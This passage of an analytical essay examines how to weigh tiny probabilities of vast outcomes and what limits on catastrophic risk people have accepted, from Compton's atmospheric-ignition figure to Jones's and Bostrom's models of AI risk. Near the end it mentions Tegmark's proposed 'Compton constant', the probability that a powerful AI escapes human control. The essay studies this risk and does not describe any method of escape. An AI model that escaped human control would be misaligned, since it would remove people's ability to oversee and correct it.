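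Timidity looks worse when the payoff is already unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a raffle with a one-in-ten chance of drawing a golden ticket, which sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change the mechanism so that 99 wins out of 100 save 10,000 lives and the other saves 999, which is surely an improvement. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original raffle is at least as good as this final version must say that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

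A discounter may have to reject the first offer, the engineer's. Suppose the golden ticket has a probability of one in 9,950, and she ignores the best outcomes when their combined probability is below one in 10,000. The chance of saving 10,000 lives is then one in 10,050, so she treats that outcome as if it saved only 999. To her, the engineer's offer just loses one life.

Timid theories also make a choice here depend on what happens in places that nobody here can affect. Suppose someone ignores any chance below one in a million. One option gives her a 2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of creating 1,000 good lives, and the other gives her a 9.99 × 10⁻⁷ chance of creating a trillion. The second is plainly better. Suppose also that, whatever she chooses, 1,000 good lives will exist in a distant galaxy in exactly the circumstances in which the second option would succeed. With the first option, the chance that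 there will be 1,000 good lives somewhere is now 1.001 × 10⁻⁶, just above the cut-off. With the second, every life still depends on a chance below the cut-off. She therefore chooses the first option, which has about a five-hundredth of the probability of creating a billionth as many lives, because of what happens in a galaxy she cannot affect.

Recklessness can also lead to bad outcomes. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, imagines Satan offering Pascal a coin toss. Heads will bring a vast number of happy planets, and tails will bring fifty years of excruciating pain for everyone on Earth, after which Satan will repeat the offer. The chance that the coin lands heads even once in about 20 million offers is less than one in a googolplex. Satan raises the number of planets until the expected value is high enough, and Pascal accepts every time. The result is almost certainly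 a billion years of torture, even though some people defend maximizing expected value as the policy that almost certainly turns out best in the long run.

Beckstead and Thomas's main objection is more abstract. A reckless person must regard some gamble resembling the St Petersburg game as better than every one of its possible results, and it is hard to see how an option could be worth more than anything it might lead to. If she were offered two independent games of this kind, she would give up her winnings from the first, whatever they were, to play the second. Yet the games are identical, so she can't think that the second is better than the first.

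### Does the argument favour either side?

Hayden Wilkinson thinks that fanaticism is the lesser evil. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, reconstructs Wilkinson's favourite argument for it. Suppose that someone judges a certain long shot to be no better than a modest sure good. She cares about the total value in the world, which includes how well people lived in the Indus Valley thousands of years ago, something she knows very little about. Tarsney showed that if her uncertainty is wide enough and has heavy tails, it can make the long shot stochastically dominate the sure good, in which case the long shot is better.

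But suppose that she could spend years on research and learn exactly how good those lives were. The background would then be a fixed amount, and whatever that amount was, she would return to her judgement that the long shot was no better. So she can predict now that the research would change her mind. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. The woman who paid $5 to be rid of an offer was in a similar position, since she too made a judgement that she knew she would reverse once she learned more.

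Russell shows that the premises of Wilkinson's argument contradict one another. Wilkinson needs a reflection principle, that if one option would be no better than another whatever one learned, then it is no better now. Consider two independent St Petersburg-style gambles, where the second has slightly better prizes at the same odds. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But it will pay some finite amount, and a fanatic thinks any finite amount is worse than playing the first gamble. By the reflection principle, the second gamble is therefore not better. Fanaticism is thus inconsistent with the combination of stochastic dominance and reflection, so Wilkinson can't use both to support it.

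Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies has a similar problem. It seems to rest on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it remains better when we add the same distant events to both. Russell's counterexample uses three lotteries over happy lives. Lottery W produces 2, 4, 8, … lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. Lotteries X and Y each produce 1, 3, 7, … lives with the same probabilities, so W is better than either. We can link the three lotteries with one extra coin flip. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives one less than twice W's result. On tails, X and Y swap results.

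| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

Separability implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy is better than X here and Y there. But both pairs always produce exactly 2w lives, so if only the number of lives matters, neither pair is better and separability is false. What is best here then sometimes depends on distant galaxies, whether or not one is timid.

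One can revive both arguments for fanaticism by restricting the principle each relies on. Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes causes no contradiction and, given the other premises, still implies fanaticism. But the reason for believing it, that distant events are irrelevant, equally supports the unrestricted principle, which is false. Russell therefore calls the situation unstable. The unrestricted principles count against fanaticism, their restricted versions count in favour of it, and every consistent combination is strange. He thinks it premature to be confident in any of them.

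His results don't make cut-offs a good way to avoid fanaticism, however. The tidiest ways are a bounded utility function, which satisfies reflection, and Tarsney's theory, which leaves many long shots unranked. Discounting violates even the modest principle that if two options are equally good unless some event happens, the one that would be better if it happened is better overall. When the event's probability is below the cut-off, the discounter ranks the options as equal. Discounting satisfies fewer of the principles that make a theory of choice attractive than other ways of refusing long shots do.

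### Would a cut-off dismiss existential risk?

People often propose cut-offs to resist arguments like Bostrom's, in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs everything else. Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities is not enough by itself to resist these arguments. In the thesis, Kosonen distinguishes the probability of a catastrophe, the size of the future it would destroy, and the probability that one's own action makes a difference.

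The probability of a catastrophe is not tiny on most estimates. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, which is a hundred times Buffon's cut-off. Suppose a project would lower that chance by 10⁻¹¹. Someone who trims each option's best and worst results still counts both extinction and survival, because neither is improbable enough to trim, so she counts the project's benefit in full, as 10⁻¹¹ times the value of survival.

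Trimming can reduce that value. Buffon's cut-off and Condorcet's both exclude Newberry's one-in-a-million chance of settling the whole Solar System, which reduces the expected future from 10²¹ lives to the Earth-only figure of 10¹⁴. If the project costs as much as saving a thousand lives, the ratio falls from 10⁷ to 1. The cut-off hardly matters if the future is short anyway. With a constant extinction risk of 1% a century, Buffon's cut-off removes everything beyond 916 centuries, but the expected future shrinks only from 99 centuries to 98.99.

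The result is different for someone who applies the cut-off to her chance of making a difference. The probability that the project is what saves humanity is 10⁻¹¹, so she ignores it under Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off, but not under Monton's. As with the anti-asteroid missiles, suppose a billion people could each fund such a project, and the effects add up. Together they would remove the whole 1% risk, but each of them would decline. Kosonen considers letting people count the difference they would make together, which would bring the probability back above the cut-off. They would then have to decide who belongs to the group. The same donation gets a probability of one in a hundred if the donor counts herself among a billion people, but one in 100 million if she counts only the thousand people in her town.

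## How much risk of catastrophe have people accepted, and on what grounds?

Engineers, regulators and scientists set limits on acceptable risk despite philosophical objections to fixed cut-offs. Some limits are conventions, which people adopt because the figure seems low enough or because others already use it. Others are break-even probabilities, at which the expected harm equals the expected benefit, so they depend on how large the benefit would be. Conventional limits tend to be one in a million or lower, while an economist who weighed extinction against faster growth and longer lives derived break-even limits ranging from about 1% to more than 90%.

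### Three in a million

The best-known limit on a risk to all life comes from the project that built the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested to a group of physicists at Berkeley that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could cause more fusion, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train across the country to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, his superior in the project, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. They concluded that they needed more experiments.

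Compton's limit appeared in print seventeen years later, in a magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Compton told Buck he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", and so the project continued.

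This evidence is thin because it is one writer's report of a conversation that took place long after the event. The number has also changed in the retelling, and Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Buck also reports Compton saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance of ending mankind, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any such chance.

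Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure. He reasons that a man wrongly accused of gambling with humanity's future would surely have corrected the record, and as far as Kent knows, Compton never tried. Kent's inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that anyone had calculated the figure.

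No known calculation could have produced it. Bethe concluded in 1942 that igniting the atmosphere was incredibly unlikely. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis. They compared the rate at which fusion would produce energy in very hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation, and assumed the more dangerous value wherever a quantity was uncertain. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", shrank at higher temperatures but stayed above 1, so the reaction would die out.

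A safety factor is a ratio of energies, and converting it into a probability requires an estimate of how wrong the inputs might be. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no such estimate. The report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but gives no number. When Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. In the interview Horgan published, Bethe also said that Compton had not seen his calculations or Konopinski's much better ones.

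Bethe insisted in a 1976 letter, which Inside Science quotes, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Wiescher and Langanke conclude that scientists could not yet rule ignition out. Measurements at an Oak Ridge accelerator in the 1950s supported Bethe about the physics, showing that fusion was less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed.

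Before those measurements, the risk depended on the chance of a mistake, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the theory was flawed, and a 0.3% chance of ignition if it was, would have been enough to reach three in a million. Someone could reasonably have put both numbers much lower, but only by judgement.

The figure also does not follow from what was at stake. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war had killed tens of millions, and anyone who counted only living people and expected the bomb to shorten the war could have defended a much higher limit. Someone who also counted the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's Earth-only estimate would have faced an expected loss of 30 billion lives and wanted a much lower limit.

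### Limits for waste, aircraft and Martian rock

Similar figures appear in standards for much smaller dangers. Kent describes the rules that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board set for the disposal of solid nuclear waste. The yearly risk of serious harm had to be below one in 100,000, and operators had to keep looking for ways to reduce it until it was below one in a million. These limits applied to the group most exposed because of where or how they lived, typically a few to a few hundred people. The Board also held that people at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now.

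Aviation regulators based their limit on past accidents. Under their guidance for large aircraft, each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe may have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a total limit for system failures of one in ten million per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the total equally among them.

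The guidance acknowledges that the figure of a hundred is arbitrary. But because the regulators fixed the total before dividing it, a designer can't make a risk acceptable by describing it as many smaller ones. The limit is also based on a long record of accidents, which gives some idea of how much risk passengers have been willing to accept, though no such record exists for catastrophes that would kill everyone.

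In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that missions bringing rock back from Mars have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle above a certain minute size into the Earth's environment. Engineers can try to estimate that chance from tests of seals and containers. Because the limit covers only release, they don't need to estimate the chance that such a particle would carry something alive or do any harm, which they can't do.

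The chance of harm must be lower than the chance of release, perhaps much lower. But a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean 8,000 expected deaths per mission if the organism were certain to kill all eight billion people now alive, compared with one expected death per 200,000 missions if it were certain to kill only five. Anyone applying a conventional risk limit to a global catastrophe therefore needs to adjust it for the number of people at risk.

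### Kent's adjustment for the number of lives

Kent makes this adjustment for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Dar and colleagues had put the risk that ten years of operation would destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying this by the six billion people then alive gives at most 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven review's weakest numerical bound, 10⁻⁵, gives at most 60,000. Kent is sure the authorities would not have approved the collider if they had known it would kill exactly 120 members of the public, and he guesses that most people would set the acceptable number below ten.

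Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the lower bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent defends the multiplication with two principles from standard risk analysis. A community should regard a gamble as no better than its expected value, and N deaths should count as at least N times as bad as one. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

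Both principles are open to dispute. The axioms of expected utility theory allow an agent to seek risk with lives as well as avoid it, and someone with an upper limit on utility rejects the second principle when N is large enough. But it would be odd to reject the principles only when the victims are the whole human race, and De Rújula's remark doesn't explain why they should fail in that case.

Kent then compares the collider with the radiological standard. If the highest acceptable risk to about five lives is one in a million a year, the acceptable expected loss is five millionths of a life a year. For the same expected loss, a catastrophe that would kill six billion people could have a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. To include future generations, he supposes that ten billion people will be alive at any time for the next billion years, each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁷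 lives, about ten million times as many, and lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² a year.

Some people at Brookhaven and CERN had discussed a more lenient standard, the "asteroid test". An asteroid ten kilometres across, large enough to threaten human extinction, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because some people might survive the impact, the test sets the acceptable limit for an artificial risk lower, at about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent objects that one danger doesn't justify adding another. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. People may also be able to deflect asteroids, so we may not have to accept the natural risk.

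The table puts these limits in the same terms, assuming 200 people on an aircraft.

| Limit | Probability | People at risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste site | 10⁻⁶ a year | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year |
| One type of aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ an hour | 200 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ an hour |
| Compton's reported figure | 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | 2.3 billion | 7,000 |
| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ a year | 6 billion | 6 a year |
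| Kent, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ a year | 6 billion | 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year |

Showing that an experiment met Kent's limit would be very hard. The bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the collider's risk over ten years is two million times too high, and it would take three quadrillion years without a catastrophe to show from the record alone that the limit was met. Kent anticipates the complaint that such limits are utopian and would stop all progress, and replies that nobody had seriously tried to meet them. He thinks the collider's operators could have lowered the bound a great deal by paying for more theoretical work, or by testing the new physics cautiously before running the full experiment.

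Kent's limit also leaves out the benefits of the experiment, as he partly concedes. If 10⁻¹⁵ were a break-even probability, a year of collider experiments would be worth only six millionths of a life, and physics research is probably worth more than that. The radiological standard was designed to set how far operators should reduce a risk that they know how to reduce, not to serve as a break-even probability. Kent allows that a small chance of a discovery that saved many lives might justify a larger risk, although a small chance of a harmful discovery would count against it. Working out how much larger would require estimating the benefits and comparing them with the loss.

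### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

Jones makes that comparison for artificial intelligence. A simplified version of his second model shows where the limit comes from. Measure consumption as a multiple of what the average American consumes today, and let u be the welfare it brings. If society adopts the technology and survives, its welfare rises from u(now) to u(later), and the break-even risk of extinction is, as before,

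δ* = 1 − u(now)/u(later).

Jones sets u(now) at 6 because he values a year of life at about six times yearly consumption. He bases this on estimates that preventing the death of a 40-year-old American, who might live 40 more years, is worth about $10 million.

The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, or the curvature of utility. If the curvature is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to her of an extra dollar. If it is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and if it is 3, to an eighth. With c for consumption and u = 6 at c = 1, the three utility functions are

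- 6 + log c for a curvature of 1, where log is the natural logarithm;
- 7 − 1/c for a curvature of 2;
- 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for a curvature of 3.

The first has no upper limit. The second can never exceed 7, so no amount of consumption justifies a risk above 1 − 6/7, or 1/7. The third can never exceed 6.5, so the maximum justified risk is 1 − 6/6.5, or 1/13.

| Consumption is multiplied by | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
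|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| no limit | any risk below 100% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The three columns give fairly similar limits when consumption doubles, but when it rises tenfold, the first limit is more than twice the second. American income per person has already risen more than tenfold, growing about 18-fold since 1870. Even with logarithmic utility, consumption would have to rise by a factor of about 3 × 10²³ to justify a 90% chance of extinction.

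The limits in the full model are lower because Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year without the new technology. Extinction would then destroy a future richer than the present, and the technology would improve less on what people could expect without it. He discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the yearly chance of dying. With these numbers, the limit of 1/7 falls by half, to 7.1%, and the limit of 1/13 falls by two thirds, to 2.6%.

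All these limits are thousands of times higher than Compton's, mainly because the rewards are so large. For small rewards, the curvature hardly matters, and a risk is worth taking if consumption rises by a proportion more than six times the risk. A risk of three in a million would require a permanent rise of 0.0018%, which is 72 cents a year for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. The collider's bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would require about half a cent a year. Someone who accepts Jones's method and expects physics to make everyone at least that much richer should have approved the collider at that risk, which Kent considered unacceptable.

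Counting future generations lowers Kent's limit by a factor of ten million, because he includes them among the potential victims but leaves out what they might gain. It makes no difference in the simplified version of Jones's model, since everyone who would miss out on life after a catastrophe would also enjoy the higher consumption if all went well. Jones's treatment seems fair for a technology with permanent benefits. But an experiment whose benefits last only a few decades gives distant generations almost nothing in return for the risk, so Kent's treatment is closer to the truth there.

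### Whose curvature?

Assuming a utility curvature of 2 instead of 1 changes the decision more than any likely improvement in the evidence would. In Jones's first model, a society with a curvature of 1 (logarithmic utility) that faces a 1% yearly risk runs the technology for 40 years, at a total risk of one in three. With a curvature of 2, it stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. With a curvature of 3, it stops after less than two and a half years, at a total risk of 2%.

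Jones prefers curvatures above 1. He finds it unappealing that a society with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption, and he notes that much of the economic literature also uses higher values. The first reason is like choosing a ceiling on value based on the gambles it would permit, so it can't independently justify refusing those gambles. Some evidence supports the second, because economists can study how people save and insure. But that evidence concerns ordinary changes in income, and nobody has observed how much people value the thousandth doubling of their consumption.

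People who agree about the curvature may still disagree about the risk. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where c is their consumption relative to the average American's. That is 6 for the average American and 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. If the technology raises consumption by 10% a year at a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, so the average American should refuse it and the poorer person should accept it. No single limit on the risk can suit them both, because the same catastrophe would kill them both.

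### Longer lives as the reward

If utility is bounded, extra consumption is a poor reward for risking extinction, but extra years of life can still be a good one. Jones supposes that artificial intelligence might halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His total discount rate would then fall from 2% to 1.5%. If each year of life stayed as good as before, the future would be worth a third more, and a 25% risk of extinction would offset the gain. The next table gives the limits from his full model.

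| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a curvature of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy does far more to raise the limit than replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit. Jones lowers the discount rate almost as far as the model allows and again considers infinite consumption. Without longer lives, the limit falls to 3.1% for a curvature of 2 and 0.9% for a curvature of 3, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With longer lives, it rises above 90% for both, because the benefit of a lower death rate continues indefinitely and is worth a great deal at a low discount rate. Part of this effect comes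 from population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, but he shows that growth isn't essential. If the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future, doubling their lifespan doubles total welfare, which justifies a risk of up to 50%.

These very high limits assume that the risky technology is the only way to get longer lives. If ordinary medicine would produce the same improvement a century later, taking the risk would gain only one century of longer lives, while extinction would still destroy the whole future. For someone who hardly discounts the future, the acceptable risk would fall to almost zero. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger.

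The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds decisions about pausing to Jones's framework. Its author later found an error in the code, which had selected choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. After the correction, pausing was the best choice in some cases. So even a simple model with invented risks can produce wrong recommendations for months or years before anyone notices.

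In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when to develop a system far more capable than humans if only the interests of people now alive count. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of existing people if the risk of catastrophe is below 97%. For someone with 40 years left, a break-even risk of 97% corresponds to a reward of about 1,300 years of life if the launch succeeds.

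The paper's other models account for progress in safety, quality of life, and the possibility that extra years become less valuable as a life gets longer. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best policy for many settings is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had the capability, then pause briefly before using it fully. Bostrom thus favours some delay at the point where he thinks it would do the most good.

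The 97% figure doesn't count the loss of future generations. In the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had also planned to analyse the question from an impersonal standpoint, concerned with minimising existential risk, but left that for future work. He adds that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors too. Comparing average life expectancy also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live very long lives. Jones notes a similar limitation in his own models, where a 10% risk of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they would set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

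The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects such gambles. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent and treats Bostrom's paper as an example of it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and the two closest members of his family, so any sane passenger would decline.

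Accepting the taxi driver's offer would also be a mistake under expected value theory. If everyone in the car has about 40 years to live, saving five minutes is worth a risk of only about one in four million, so the risk the driver offers is more than 40,000 times too high. The example doesn't refute Bostrom, because he thinks the reward is centuries of life, not five minutes. But the driver does ask his passengers before he jumps, while neither Jones's formula nor Bostrom's life expectancies require anyone's consent. A person might reasonably refuse to let a company take a 1% risk with her family's lives, even if the company had calculated that she would gain on average.

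### A Compton constant for AI

These limits are useful only if someone can estimate the risk. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper report, describes a proposal by Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark says it isn't enough for companies to "feel good about it". According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he also thinks that if several companies agreed on the calculation, there would be political pressure to act on the result. He calculates a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity.

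The name "Compton constant" is unfortunate, because Compton's figure probably didn't come from a calculation. The newspaper report also repeats the version of the story that puts the figure at one in three million. Los Alamos physicists had an equation for the energy that hot air would gain and lose, and they could later check its inputs with an accelerator. Nobody has a comparable equation for whether an AI system would escape control, so a Compton constant would depend much more on judgement.

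Publishing a calculation would still have some value because others could see which assumptions produced the answer and dispute them, as Kent did with the collider bounds. Agreement among several companies would be weaker evidence, since they might share mistaken assumptions and an interest in a low number. The companies would also need to decide in advance what number would make them stop. If losing control meant extinction, a 90% chance of it would exceed every limit in Jones's main table except the two for infinite consumption with nearly logarithmic utility. At 5%, society should go ahead in some of his cases and refuse in others.

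The risk that most forecasters report is too high for concern about AI to be a new version of Pascal's wager, as critics sometimes call it. In Pascal's wager, the stake is so large that the probability hardly matters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of extinction from all causes were 1% and 6%, and limits like Jones's depend on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%, not on 10⁵² future lives. The comparison is fairer when someone argues that a donation is worthwhile because it might lower the risk by 10⁻¹¹, or refuses to say how probable the catastrophe is because the stakes are so high. Critics may also object that forecasters have no record from which to derive their 1%, but this objection applies equally to a critic's estimate of one in a billion.
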